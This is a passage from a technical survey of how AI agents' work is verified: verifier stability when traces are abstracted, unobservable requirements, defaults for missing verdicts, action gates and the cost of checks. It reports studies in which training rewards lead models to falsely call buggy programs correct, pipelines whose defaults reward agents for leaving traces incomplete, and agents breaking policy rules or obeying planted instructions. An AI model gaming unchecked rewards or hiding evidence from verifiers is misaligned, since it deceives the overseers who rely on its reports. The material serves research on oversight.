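A trace can also lose information between the recorder and the verifier. Sheshanarayana and Goli use the term "verification transport" for whether a verifier that judges a run correctly from the full record also judges it correctly when the same run arrives in another form. They call the three changes described earlier abstraction (collapsed steps), delegation (a sub-agent's hidden work) and compaction (missing early history).

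The failure rate counts only the runs that the verifier first judged correctly:

failure rate = (correct verdicts that become wrong or missing after the change) / (correct verdicts on the full record)

Suppose a verifier judges 150 of 200 runs correctly from the full record, and 105 of those verdicts stay correct after abstraction. The failure rate is 45/150, or 30%. The rate excludes the 50 runs the verifier misjudged from the full record, so it measures the verifier's stability rather than its accuracy.

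The overall rates given earlier don't show the large differences between models and procedures. The table shows failure rates under abstraction on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents do the user's task without obeying instructions planted in the content they read.

| Model | Gives a verdict directly | First judges whether the evidence is sufficient | May request hidden steps |
|---|---|---|---|
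| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.4% | 95.2% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6% | 16.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15.1% | 41.7% | 55.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.1% | 18.4% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.2% | 23.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8.7% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.8% | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest failure rate in the first column and the highest in the second. That doesn't make it a bad verifier, because most of the second procedure's failures under abstraction were abstentions, which are reasonable when the hidden steps might include an action that a planted instruction caused.

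The direct procedure's low rates obscure a worse problem, which is that hiding steps mostly helped bad runs. Sheshanarayana and Goli measured this on the two benchmarks with clear pass and fail labels. After one of the three changes, direct verifiers passed 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected from the full record, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had correctly passed. Perhaps the hidden steps included the suspicious action.

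Thinking again about the same reduced evidence did not help. In a fourth procedure, the model audited its first judgment without receiving anything new. The audit repaired 8.7% of the judgments that were wrong or unusable and spoiled 28.5% of those that were correct. Restoring the original steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts across all the procedures and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. Some of that recovery is luck, since merely asking again also recovers some verdicts.

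Letting the verifier request the hidden steps worked very well for two models in the table and badly for several others. If a requirement depends on particular steps, having the pipeline send them is safer than waiting for the verifier to request them. The experiments altered stored recordings in fixed ways, so a good summary in a live system might preserve more of what the verifier needs.

Sun and colleagues found an example by accident. A task required version 1.36.8 of a software package. In the converted record of one successful attempt, a copy of an earlier directory listing had replaced the output of the version command. The first model, gpt-5.6-luna, found no output that showed the version and rejected the attempt. The stronger gpt-5.6-terra noticed that the version could be established from the record in other ways, and accepted the attempt.

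### The check cannot run where the verifier is

In the last two of the six missed tasks, Agent-as-a-Verifier could not run the decisive checks. One task asked for masks that mark the cells in an image, and checking them required MobileSAM, an image-segmentation model that the verifier's sandbox could not run. The verifier marked every attempt "unverified" and then ranked the attempts by how many of their smaller claims it had verified, which did not reliably show whether the masks were right.

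A sandbox may have such limits for good reasons. This one had no network access, partly so that a verifier checking past work would not use a live website that had changed since the work was done. But the restriction also rules out some legitimate checks, and a verifier can have all the delivered files and still lack the program needed to test them.

When the best check can't run, Agent-as-a-Verifier may use a weaker one, but it must first record why every stronger check was unavailable. It may test a narrower condition and list the assumptions that connect it to the real one, or read the code without running it. A weaker check can support the work but can't refute it, and it lowers the verdict from "verified" to "supported". For R4 of the refund example, a verifier with no program to recalculate the spreadsheet could read every formula and look for references to missing sheets. Finding none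 would support R4, assuming no formula fails for another reason.

In both cases where Sauron ran out of budget before finishing a check, it marked requirements unmet that the annotators had marked met, when abstaining would have been accurate.

### Which mistakes better routing can fix

When a check cannot run, better routing can fix the problem if another verifier has the necessary software. For example, the masks could go to a machine with MobileSAM installed. Better routing can also fix most losses from abstraction, delegation and compaction if the pipeline keeps the original record and sends the relevant part to the verifier.

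Routing helps with circular checks only if it accounts for who can write to each source. A plain observability matrix may mark a verifier as able to check a requirement because it can open the database, even if the agent filled in the relevant field. The designer should note next to each mark who can change the evidence. Some tasks still have no independent reference. If the agent's repaired database is the only surviving copy, sending the check to another verifier won't reveal what the original contained.

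Changing the verifier or evidence source does not settle what a requirement means. When Sun and colleagues replaced gpt-5.6-luna with the stronger gpt-5.6-terra on selected tasks, errors in finding and using evidence were fixed, but the overly literal reading and the circular check remained. People have to decide what the requirements mean, for example by judging a few finished runs and rewriting each requirement where they disagree with the verifier.

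Better routing improves a pipeline less when its verifiers already have access to the evidence they need. For Sauron, 62 of the 65 disagreements were about wording, so a better route would have changed almost nothing. In the same test, Autorubric had access to only the request and the reply, and it made 688 mistakes. A developer with a verifier like Autorubric should fix its access to evidence before rewriting the requirements.

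## What should happen to a requirement that no verifier can observe?

R6 has an empty row in the refund table because none of the shop's verifiers can observe whether the money reached the customer's bank. The pipeline still has to do something about R6 on every job. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 refunds a month and 20 never arrive, perhaps because the customers closed their accounts. If the pipeline ignores R6, it reports 1,000 completed refunds, and the shop hears about the 20 only if customers complain. If it waits for proof of R6, it holds up all 1,000, including the 980 that arrived.

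### Two kinds of gap

Huang uses an assurance ledger to record what the telecom tests did and did not settle. The ledger gives each obligation a standard of proof. An obligation is *addressed* if at least one configured method could produce evidence that meets the standard, and *established* if a method has produced it. This leaves two gaps, the obligations that no method addresses and those that are addressed but not established.

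| Obligation | Standard | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules, including the 2 GB limit on top-ups | No violation in the 456 runs | Established | Each rule applied in at least 83 runs, and the agent never broke it |
| The other 13 rules | No violation in the 456 runs | Addressed, not established | The agent broke each of them at least once |
| The agent passes the outcome check | No failure in the 456 runs | Addressed, not established | 231 runs failed |
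| The agent rarely breaks any rule in real use | A limit on the probability | Unaddressed | No method measures this risk |
| The agent never restores a line whose contract has actually ended | True in every possible run | Unaddressed | No source shows the true state of the contract |
| Rules missing from the list | Any | Unaddressed | Nobody has written them down |

The two gaps call for different work. For the 13 broken rules, the checker worked, so the agent needs fixing. For contracts that have actually ended, fixing the agent would not let anyone confirm that it obeys the rule, because the evidence does not exist. The same is true of R6.

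If the list of obligations stays the same, adding a method can only shrink the first gap or leave it unchanged. Finding a new requirement can enlarge the gap, so a growing gap may only mean that the company understands its own policy better.

Huang's four methods left 49 of the 456 runs unflagged. Reporting these runs as compliant would be a mistake, because each method detects only one kind of failure. For example, someone could mislead an agent with facts that are all true but chosen to give a false impression. Each fact would pass a check, the agent would break no listed rule, and what it had read would support its actions. Only an independent audit, or a method aimed at a new kind of failure, can show how many of the 49 runs were sound.

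### Why a good outcome score is not enough

A company may know how often its agent fails the outcome check and hope that this also limits how often the agent breaks a rule. Huang shows what else it needs to know. Let *F* be the event that a run fails the outcome check, and *V* the event that the agent breaks the rule. Every run that breaks the rule either fails the outcome check or passes it:

P(*V*) = P(*V* and *F*) + P(*V* and not *F*)

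The first term cannot exceed P(*F*), the probability of failing the outcome check. If P(*F*) is at most *u*, and the probability of a violation that the outcome check passes is at most *b*, then

P(*V*) ≤ *u* + *b*

If *u* is 5% and *b* is 3%, the agent breaks the rule in at most 8% of runs. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence.

Without knowing *b*, we can't infer from a low *u* that the agent follows the rule. An agent could pass the outcome check and break the rule in every run, which would make *u* 0 and the violation rate 100%. Repeating the outcome check on more tasks or training a monitor to predict its verdicts does not help, because neither measures *b*.

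In the telecom runs, *b* was large. The agent broke at least one of the nineteen counted rules in 338 of the 456 runs, and 160 of those 338 passed the outcome check. So *u* was about 51% of all runs and *b* about 35%, which gives a limit of 86%. The actual share of runs with a violation was lower, at 74%, because 53 runs failed the outcome check without breaking any of the counted rules. Of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check, 71% broke a rule.

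To estimate *b*, someone has to check a sample of runs with a verifier that can observe the violation. If none of 99 independent, randomly chosen runs both broke the rule and passed the outcome check, *b* is at most 3% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. For one telecom rule that held in all 456 runs, Huang therefore counts the 114 tasks instead, which raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 0.66% to 2.6%.

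### Four ways to record a missing verdict

The simplest rule is to count an unsettled requirement as met. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) does this in its headline scores. Its system checks individual turns of booking and customer-service assistants, and each of its checkers may abstain. Without paid calls to a language model, it settled 81 to 91% of the criteria. If no checker finds a fault in a turn but at least one criterion stays unsettled, the system labels the turn "undecided", and the headline scores count it as acceptable. This gives every turn a verdict, but an undecided turn passes even if it violates an unsettled criterion.

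Sauron counts an unsettled requirement as unmet. Sanayei and colleagues tell its investigators that "there is no abstention". An investigator that cannot settle a requirement must mark it unmet, add a missing-evidence marker, and write a note for human reviewers about what is wrong or missing. If the budget runs out first, the software marks the remaining requirements the same way but without the note. R6 counts as a failure in the score, but the record shows that it was never checked.

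This rule is strict only for requirements that describe good behaviour. Sauron is instructed to award a requirement that describes bad behaviour if the behaviour occurred, so "not awarded" is the good result. By default, Sauron therefore records misconduct it could not observe as not having happened. For a pipeline's default to be cautious, it has to depend on whether each requirement describes good or bad behaviour.

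If a verifier counts missing evidence as failure without marking those cases, its errors are hard to diagnose. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a language model had to accept or reject an agent's steps before they ran. In one setting it rejected 29 sound cases, and in 14 of them its stated reason was a lack of evidence. A developer who saw only the verdicts might have tried to correct the model's judgment in all 29 cases, when about half may have needed more information.

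Veritas, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves such a requirement unchecked, which affects the overall pass or fail result the same way as counting it as met. If none of the requirements can be checked, the list of checks is empty and "every check passed" is trivially true. *ADF-EA* avoids this by confirming a step only if it has at least one requirement and all of its requirements are satisfied.

Finally, a system can withhold full verification. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, by Sun and colleagues, does this with a "partial" verdict. *VeriCUA* marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It reports success only when every hard requirement is met, and failure when any is unmet. If none is unmet but at least one is unknown, the task gets neither label.

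Suppose a refund run meets requirements R1 to R5, but no verifier can observe R6. The pipeline releases work only when no requirement on the record is unmet or open.

| Rule for R6 | Score | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as met | 6 of 6 | Release |
| Count it as unmet | 5 of 6 | Hold |
| Declare it unchecked | 5 of 5 | Release |
| Withhold full verification | 5 met, 1 open | Hold, or ask a person |

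The first rule gives R6 a pass rate of 100% over the month's 1,000 refunds, and the second gives 0%. The true rate is 98%, which neither rule measures. Publishing both the share of requirements the verifiers settled and the share of those that were met is more informative. The second figure alone can be misleading, because a verifier can raise it by abstaining on requirements that agents often fail.

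Withholding verification is the most accurate of the four, but every refund will then end as "partial", and a rule that releases only "verified" work will never release one. The shop has to decide in advance whether an open R6 is acceptable when everything else holds, and who may accept it. It should not send the work back to the agent, because an agent that has already made the refund can do nothing more about the customer's bank. In the coding-agent study by Zhang and colleagues, a critic that cannot run the decisive check reports the work as unverified with a reason, and the work counts as not done. That is useful when the agent can fix the problem, for example by supplying a missing file or repairing a broken build.

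### What a missing verdict does to training

Developers also use verdicts as rewards when they train agents. If R6 is unobservable in every run and the reward is the share of requirements met, it makes little difference which default they choose. GRPO, a common training method, samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Adding the same amount to every score raises the average equally, so each attempt's distance from the average stays the same. But if the reward is paid only when all six requirements are met, counting R6 as unmet means every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing.

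The default matters more when the agent can affect whether evidence exists. Suppose the pipeline counts R2 as met whenever part of the trace is missing. An agent that skips the customer's confirmation then scores better if the trace is incomplete, so training will favour behaviour that leaves it incomplete. Counting R2 as unmet removes that incentive, but it penalises good work whenever the logging fails.

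*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when a model is rewarded for a verdict that nobody checks. In one task, the model had to say whether a program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the program fails, and it earned a reward of *r* if a checker confirmed the failure. If it answered "correct", it earned *b* without any check, because tests cannot show that a program is correct.

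On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" always earns *b*. The honest answer earns *r* only when the model finds a working counterexample, which happens with probability *p*. It therefore earns *pr* on average, and training favours it when *pr* > *b*. One code model started with *p* = 0.735, so *r* had to be more than about 1.36 times *b*.

Across seven setups with small models, every run that started above this threshold ended with the model giving the honest answer more than 20% of the time. Most runs that started well below it ended at 20% or less. Just below the threshold, some models improved quickly enough at finding counterexamples to stay honest. Raising *r* much further caused the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

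The same calculation applies to a reward for abstaining. In another setup, the model received a reward of *b* for saying "I don't know" to a school mathematics problem. When it did answer, it was right about 70% of the time, so the reward for a correct answer had to be more than about 1.43 times *b*, or the model would learn to stop answering. A reward for honest abstention therefore has to be small enough that checking the evidence still earns more on average.

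*Reflect-R1* (2026) uses a neutral reward for abstaining in a system that answers questions about long videos. In one example, a model was asked what was in a box, but the box was closed in the frame it had. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not tell, then guessed because its training had allowed no other response. Rewarding only right answers would reinforce such guesses when they were right. With the neutral reward, the model can abstain, and the system then searches the video again.

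### Refusing to judge without enough evidence

A verifier may also lack evidence because a run never tested the requirement. In the telecom study, the agent broke the rule about ended contracts in 30 of the 32 runs where that rule applied. Counting the other 424 runs as compliant would raise the compliance rate from 6% to 93%.

In *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, Zhu and Chang (2026) used a verifier that looks for planted faults in an agent using only summary records of the agent's behaviour. (The title refers to an earlier version of the verifier, whose probes gave away the faults it was supposed to find.) The agent, which is not a language model, chooses actions in a simulation where demand and stock levels change. Zhu and Chang tested the 24 components of its decision policy at three levels of demand, making 72 units. A component that the agent rarely uses leaves too little evidence to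 judge, so they built a gate that keeps such cases out of the results.

The gate works in two steps:

1. The verifier examines 15 batches of records from the fault-free agent. A unit passes if at least 14 batches contain enough evidence about it, which means a count of 12 or more.
2. The verifier compares those records with records from the current agent. Both sets must contain enough evidence in the same batch, again in at least 14 of the 15. Otherwise, each set could look large enough overall while covering different conditions.

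The verifier abstains on a unit that fails either step. Of the 72 units, 55 passed the first step and 54 of those passed the second, so it abstained on the remaining 18, a quarter of the total.

Zhu and Chang also ran the agent without any faults to see how often the verifier would still consistently report one. It did so for none of the 20 components that had passed the first step at one or more demand levels. With only 20 components, the true rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, below the 20% limit they had set beforehand.

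The verifier could still miss a fault in a unit that passed the gate. It detected a planted fault in none of the 54 admitted units when the fault affected very little of what the agent did, and in all 54 when the fault affected much more. The gate excludes units with too little evidence, but the evidence in an admitted unit can still barely reflect a fault.

### A runtime that holds back unproven work

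*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system that applies the strict rule to finished work. An agent may claim that a task is complete, but only a separate verifier with read-only access can accept the claim. Eleven conditions must all hold, including that the evidence is strong enough, the facts are up to date, the task has a clear owner, and nothing is blocking it. If any condition is in doubt, the system withholds completion.

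The system also records why it withheld a claim. "Blocked" means the task can still be rescued, but someone must be named responsible for the next step before verification can resume. "Failed" means the current attempt cannot safely continue. "Skipped" means the verifier did not accept the claim and the system has not yet decided what to do next. Without the "skipped" label, these cases could disappear from the records as missing data.

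In the published records, 1,791 of the 1,800 verification events with a known outcome were successes, or 99.5%. Nguyen and Tran warn against reading this as a success rate for tasks. Of all 1,801 events, 1,762 came from one high-volume reporting source, and only 17 came from production work. The verifier blocked eight of those 17, so it accepted about half of the production claims. The records do not show whether it was right to block the eight.

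The case study also does not establish what share of finished tasks went through verification, and it does not compare the system with one that lacks the gate. A second checker issued 518 warnings, of which two were correct, so it remained advisory and could not block work. The study shows how a runtime can refuse unproven claims and record the refusals, but it provides no evidence that refusing them improves results.

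### Adding evidence

The most direct way to close a gap is to record something new. Huang's example is a rule that an agent may send customer data only to recipients who need it for a permitted purpose. A log reader cannot check this rule from an ordinary log, which does not show where each piece of data came from, but it can if the software tracks that origin and adds it to the log. For R6, the shop could ask its payment provider for a notice when the customer's bank credits the account. If such notices are available and reliable, storing them in the database would make the database probe a qualified verifier.

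Pooling evidence, which settles R3, does nothing for R6, because none of the shop's records shows what happened at the bank.

The shop can also ask the customer, who can check their bank statement. The pipeline could send a message a few days later asking whether the $120 has arrived. A "yes" is good evidence, because a customer has little reason to say that missing money has arrived. The shop should investigate a "no", since the customer may be looking at the wrong account or hoping for a second payment. If the customer does not reply, R6 stays open.

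### Blocking the action instead

If a requirement forbids an action, the pipeline can prevent the action instead of looking for it afterwards. Huang tested this with the telecom rule about ended contracts. Under this rule, once the agent has read that a line's contract has ended, it may never restore the line. A gate cannot check what the agent will do later, but the rule can be restated in terms of the past. The agent may restore a line only if no earlier record shows that its contract has ended. The gate already has those records, so it can check this version before the call runs.

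Huang replayed the recorded runs through such a gate, and it rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. The ledger therefore has two entries for the rule. The rule is not established for the original system, because the agent broke it 30 times. With the gate, it holds in every possible run, provided that every restoration call goes through the gate, the gate keeps the earlier records, and nothing changes between the check and the action.

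The replay does not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have explained the problem to the customer, handed over to a colleague or kept trying. The rest of each recording does not show this either, because it follows a restoration that the gate would have stopped. Huang therefore gives the gated system no credit for the other 19 rules.

A gate works by refusing calls, so it cannot enforce a duty to act. Another telecom rule requires a diagnostic test after every repair to the customer's device, and the agent broke it in 23 of the 435 runs where it applied. The gate could stop the agent from closing the case until it has run the test, but that would not help if the agent never tried to close the case.

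R6 also requires something to happen, so no gate can guarantee it. A gate can remove some causes of failure, for example by blocking refunds to any account other than the one the customer paid from, but that account may still be closed.

### Restating R6

The last repair is to replace the requirement with one about recorded facts. The shop could write R6a, which requires the payment provider's record to show a completed transfer of $120 to the account the customer paid from. A database probe with access to that record can check R6a on every job.

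R6a omits the part of R6 that concerned the customer. The provider may record a transfer as completed even though the customer's bank later returns it or holds it for review. R6a and R6 agree only if every transfer the provider marks as completed also arrives.

The bound for outcome checks also measures what the shop loses. The probability that the money does not arrive is at most the probability that R6a is unmet, plus the probability that R6a is met but the money does not arrive. The database probe can measure the first probability, but the second requires outside evidence, such as replies from a random sample of customers. If R6a is unmet in 1% of refunds and the sample supports an upper limit of 2% on the second probability, at most 3% of refunds fail to arrive.

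R6a may be the fairer requirement for judging the agent, because the agent can choose the right account and amount but cannot influence the customer's bank. However, R6a does not justify telling the customer that the money has arrived, so the agent's reply should say that the shop has sent $120. The shop should add R6a to the table as a new row and keep R6's row, still empty.

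## What does observation cost, and which checks are worth running?

A designer who knows which verifiers can settle a requirement must still decide which ones are worth running. Giving a verifier access to more evidence can add almost nothing to the cost, but having a model reread the same evidence for every requirement can be expensive.

### Where the money goes

Sanayei and colleagues measured how changes to Sauron affected its cost and F1. Removing its access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. This saved no money, because Sauron searches the trace instead of reading all of it. Putting the whole trace in the prompt tripled the cost and raised F1 by 0.01. Running a separate session for each requirement raised the cost by 63% without improving F1.

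The cost of judging all 2,586 requirements in the assistant runs varied widely between verifiers:

| Verifier | Total cost | Cost per requirement | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | $76 | $0.03 | 688 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | $235 | $0.09 | 1,204 |
| Sauron | $298 | $0.12 | 65 |
| Gandalf | $388 | $0.15 | 121 |
| Archipelago | $2,058 | $0.80 | 124 |

Sauron cost $222 more than Autorubric and made 623 fewer mistakes, so each mistake avoided cost about 36 cents. Archipelago made about as many mistakes as Gandalf but cost five times as much. Archipelago makes a separate model call for each requirement and sends the extracted documents and the list of changes with every call.

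Resending evidence gets more expensive as runs get longer. In the banking tests by Dücker and colleagues, Autorubric sent the full trace with every requirement, about 357,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per request. One task cost $189 with GPT-5.4, and the researchers stopped the run. In the productivity tests, with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, Autorubric judged all 24 tasks for $1.43, less than a fifth of Gandalf's $7.68. Archipelago, also with Gemini 3 Flash, cost nearly five times as much as Gandalf in banking but a fifth as much in the productivity tests.

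Gandalf avoids some rereading by judging many requirements in one session, but very large batches lower its accuracy slightly. Dücker and colleagues varied the batch size on the 2,464 banking requirements:

| Requirements per session | F1 on unmet requirements | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

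Reducing the number of requirements per session from 64 to 16 raised F1 by 0.022 and cost about $16 more. Reducing it further to 4 cost another $46 and did not improve F1.

Verification also takes time. Sun and colleagues report that Agent-as-a-Verifier, which slowed a working agent about tenfold, took tens of minutes to verify each finished attempt, while an agent could produce one in about three minutes for two cents. Generating more attempts would not have been a good substitute, because at least one of the five attempts had already succeeded on 86 of the 89 tasks. More attempts could have helped on only the other three tasks, while choosing well among the existing attempts mattered on 36.

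### A rule for buying a check

A check is worth running if its verdicts save more than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a requirement is unmet, *L* the loss if the pipeline releases the work anyway, and *A* the cost of a false alarm, such as the time a person spends re-examining sound work. Let *c* be the cost of the check, *t* its detection rate, and *f* its false-alarm rate.

Without the check, the pipeline accepts everything and loses *pL* on average. With it, the pipeline still loses *p*(1 − *t*)*L* from missed violations, and it pays (1 − *p*)*fA* for false alarms and *c* for the check. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the value of the check:

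value = *p* · *t* · *L* − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *A* − *c*

This assumes that catching a violation avoids the whole loss. If fixing the violation also costs money, *L* should be only the part of the loss that catching it saves.

Suppose 10% of refunds fail, a missed failure costs the shop $500, and a false alarm costs $20. The table uses the rates from the planted-fault suite. Prices are per variant, which is one faulty or sound version of a run.

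| Policy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.97 | 0.02 | $0.21 | $47.93 |
| Autorubric with the trace | 0.84 | 0.13 | $0.26 | $39.40 |
| Gandalf with the trace | 0.74 | 0.07 | $0.99 | $34.75 |
| Reject everything | 1 | 1 | $0 | $32.00 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.78 | 0.42 | $0.07 | $31.37 |
| Archipelago | 0.58 | 0.50 | $0.24 | $19.76 |
| Gandalf | 0.52 | 0.43 | $0.67 | $17.59 |
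| Autorubric | 0.51 | 0.68 | $0.02 | $13.24 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Because failures are this expensive, verifiers should be compared with rejecting everything, which here means sending every refund to a person. That would save the shop $32 per job compared with accepting everything. Every verifier saves something over accepting everything, but only three save more than $32, and all three can read the trace. Giving Gandalf the trace adds 32 cents to its price and about $17 to its value.

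These rates are for faults that often appear only in the trace. On the ordinary assistant runs, Gandalf without the trace had 0.90 precision and 0.94 recall. With about 30% of requirements unmet, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%. At the same stakes, Gandalf would be worth about $46, only $2 less than Sauron.

The price of a check matters more when failures are rare or inexpensive. If one refund in 1,000 failed, Sauron would prevent 48 cents in losses but cost 40 cents in false alarms and 21 cents to run, so the shop should skip it. If 10% failed but each failure cost only $50, running Gandalf without the trace would lose the shop $5.81 per job.

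### When detection and false alarms are equal

A verifier whose observations don't depend on whether the requirement is met has equal detection and false-alarm rates. If both rates are *r*, the value becomes

value = *r* · [*pL* − (1 − *p*)*A*] − *c*

The expression in brackets is the value of rejecting everything. If it is positive, the check is worth at most that amount, because *r* cannot exceed 1, so rejecting everything is at least as good. If it is zero or negative, the check is worth no more than zero, so accepting everything is at least as good. Even a free check therefore cannot beat the better of these two policies.

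Such a check amounts to rejecting jobs at random. None of the shop's verifiers can observe R6, so the shop should compare the cost of leaving it unverified with the cost of getting new evidence, rather than seek another opinion on the old evidence.

### Why the next check depends on the last result

Suppose Sauron has passed a refund. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the refund failed drops from 10% to 0.34%:

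(0.1 × 0.03) / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0034

A second check by Gandalf with the trace would now be worth about −$1.13 if the two verifiers' mistakes were independent, and even less if the verifiers tended to misread the same evidence. Buying both checks in advance would therefore waste money on most jobs.

Two systems from October 2026 choose checks one at a time. PRIME follows fixed rules about which evidence is sufficient, while AMV-GUARD estimates probabilities and losses.

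### PRIME: follow the cheapest open route

In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study agents that review records, for example to decide whether a software vulnerability report is ready for investigation. Suppose a company accepts a report if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a curator-reviewed advisory. Each sufficient combination is an *evidence route*. If the curator's review is missing, an agent might accept the report anyway, or give up without trying the link.

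PRIME fixes the routes before the first check, so a failed check cannot lead to a change in the rules. A program outside the agent's control keeps a *ledger* that marks each condition as true, false or unknown. The conclusions have an order of strength, from "the report has a description" to "the report is ready for investigation". The program then works as follows:

1. It discards any route that contains a failed or unavailable condition.
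2. It counts the checks each remaining route still needs and ignores routes that exceed the remaining budget.
3. It targets the strongest conclusion that still has a route, and the cheapest route to that conclusion.
4. It shows the agent the missing checks and lets the agent choose the next one. After each result, it updates the ledger and finds the target again.
5. It refuses any conclusion without a complete route. While a stronger one is within reach, it also holds back weaker reports and answers up to three attempts to stop with reminders.

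In an optional step called completion, the program runs the remaining checks itself when the agent finally stops.

Each new check uses one call from the budget, even if it settles several conditions. Each attempt to report a conclusion also uses one call, even if the attempt is refused. Repeating an identical check uses no calls because the program has stored the result, and stopping uses none either. The budget does not count the model's own thinking or any extra calls to the model, so it measures access to evidence rather than total resource use.

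PRIME ignores how likely a condition is to hold, which can make it spend its budget badly. Khosravi and Huo give an example with three conclusions and five conditions, where only condition 2 is false:

- **Weakest conclusion:** condition 1, or condition 3.
- **Middle conclusion:** conditions 1 and 2, or conditions 3 and 4.
- **Strongest conclusion:** conditions 1, 5 and 2, checked in that order.

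Checking conditions 3 and 4 would establish the middle conclusion in two calls. PRIME tests the strongest conclusion first and uses three calls before detecting that condition 2 fails. It needs five calls to reach the middle conclusion, and with a budget of three or four it ends at the weakest. Khosravi and Huo prove that completion always reaches the strongest justified conclusion if the rules are correct, the checks are exact, their locations are known, and the budget covers every check that might matter.

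PRIME was tested on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions, worth 33.3, 66.7 and 100 points. Conclusions the records did not support scored zero. Because many tasks had failed conditions, the best possible average was 59.2. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, with 20 calls per task.

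The researchers also adapted five published systems to the same tools and rules. AgentSpec blocks unsupported reports, ResearchLoop works upwards from the weakest conclusion, and Proof-or-Stop pushes the agent towards the strongest. GLEAN judges the finished run. HESP chooses the checks it expects to provide the most information for their cost, and stops when one answer is at least 80% likely.

| System | Unsupported conclusions | Conclusions without complete evidence | Average score | Fields read per task |
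|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shown all the rules and results | 26.7% | 28.3% | 38.0 | 3.1 |
| AgentSpec (better version) | 0% | 0% | 40.1 | 3.1 |
| ResearchLoop | 0% | 0% | 47.7 | 3.2 |
| Proof-or-Stop | 0% | 0% | 52.0 | 4.2 |
| GLEAN | 14.4% | 14.6% | 35.0 | 3.1 |
| HESP | 0% | 11.7% | 59.2 | 3.9 |
| PRIME | 0% | 0% | 45.5 | 2.8 |
| PRIME with completion | 0% | 0% | 59.2 | 3.6 |

The zeros for PRIME follow from its design, since the benchmark used PRIME's rules as the standard and its checks were exact, so the scores are more informative. When PRIME only refused unsupported conclusions, it scored 30.1, because the agent often stopped at the first conclusion the program allowed. Suggesting checks raised the score to 45.5. Completion added less than one field per task and raised it to 59.2.

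HESP reached the same score by accepting probable answers. That worked because its probabilities came from similar tasks. When Khosravi and Huo replaced them with a uniform assumption within each hypothesis, HESP's score fell to 49.4 and it reached an unsupported conclusion on 5% of the tasks.

A simple script with no language model also reached 59.2, because the tasks listed where each piece of evidence was. In another test, each condition had three possible locations. On the tightest budget, the agent in PRIME scored 51.5 and a script that tried locations in a fixed order scored 40.3. With twice the budget, the script reached 58.5, while the agent fell to 48.8 because it stopped early. Using a model to choose where to look was worthwhile only when calls were scarce, and even then not for every model, since the agent did worse than the script with Mistral-Small-24B.

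### AMV-GUARD: pay only if the answer could change the decision

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMV-GUARD, which is designed for agents that act on facts they stored earlier and takes the stakes of each action into account. For example, an agent can reasonably use a shipping address it stored sixty days ago for routine documents, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

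A check can be worth running only if some result would change what the agent does. For example, if the agent will ship a parcel regardless of the result, the check uses resources without preventing any loss.

For a single fact and a single verifier, Wang and colleagues prove that as the stakes rise, the best choice can change from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without a check. Suppose a delivery address has a 10% chance of being wrong, declining costs $20, and a $1 check gives the right answer 90% of the time. The agent should proceed if a wrong delivery would cost less than about $51, check if it would cost between $51 and $1,540, and decline without checking if it would cost more. Even after the check confirmed the address, there would be a 1.2% chance that it was wrong, and above $1,540 that risk would leave too little benefit from shipping to justify the $1 check.

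AMV-GUARD extends this to several facts and verifiers:

1. A language model and a set of rules list the facts that the proposed action depends on. The system records which verifiers cover each fact, how reliable they are and what they charge.
2. A statistical model estimates the chance that each stored fact is wrong, based on features such as its age, its source and any conflicting records.
3. For every verifier within the budget, the system compares the expected loss of deciding now with the verifier's price plus the expected loss after its answer. It runs the verifier with the largest saving.
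4. If no single check saves anything, it looks for a useful pair of checks.
5. It updates its estimates after each answer and repeats the comparison. When no check is worthwhile, it proceeds if the remaining risk is acceptable and declines otherwise. If a required fact is very likely wrong, it sends the action back to the agent for a new plan.

The fourth step matters because two checks can be worth running together even when neither is worth running alone. Suppose an action depends on two facts, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake costs $500. Declining costs $20, and a perfect check of either fact costs $1. Confirming one fact leaves an expected loss of $50 from the other, so the agent would still decline. If it checks the second fact whenever the first is confirmed, its average cost falls from $20 to $5.70. In development tests, looking for pairs of checks raised the share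 of safe actions that AMV-GUARD allowed from 17% to 100%.

The main test used 640 simulated tasks from the ToolSandbox benchmark, each with three sets of verifier responses. AMV-Static has the same information as AMV-GUARD but does not change its choice of verifiers in response to results. EnvProbe and CTA are adapted from earlier systems that also decide what to check before acting. Costs are in the benchmark's own units, not dollars.

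| Policy | Harmful actions allowed | Verification cost | Cases where an approved action ran | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
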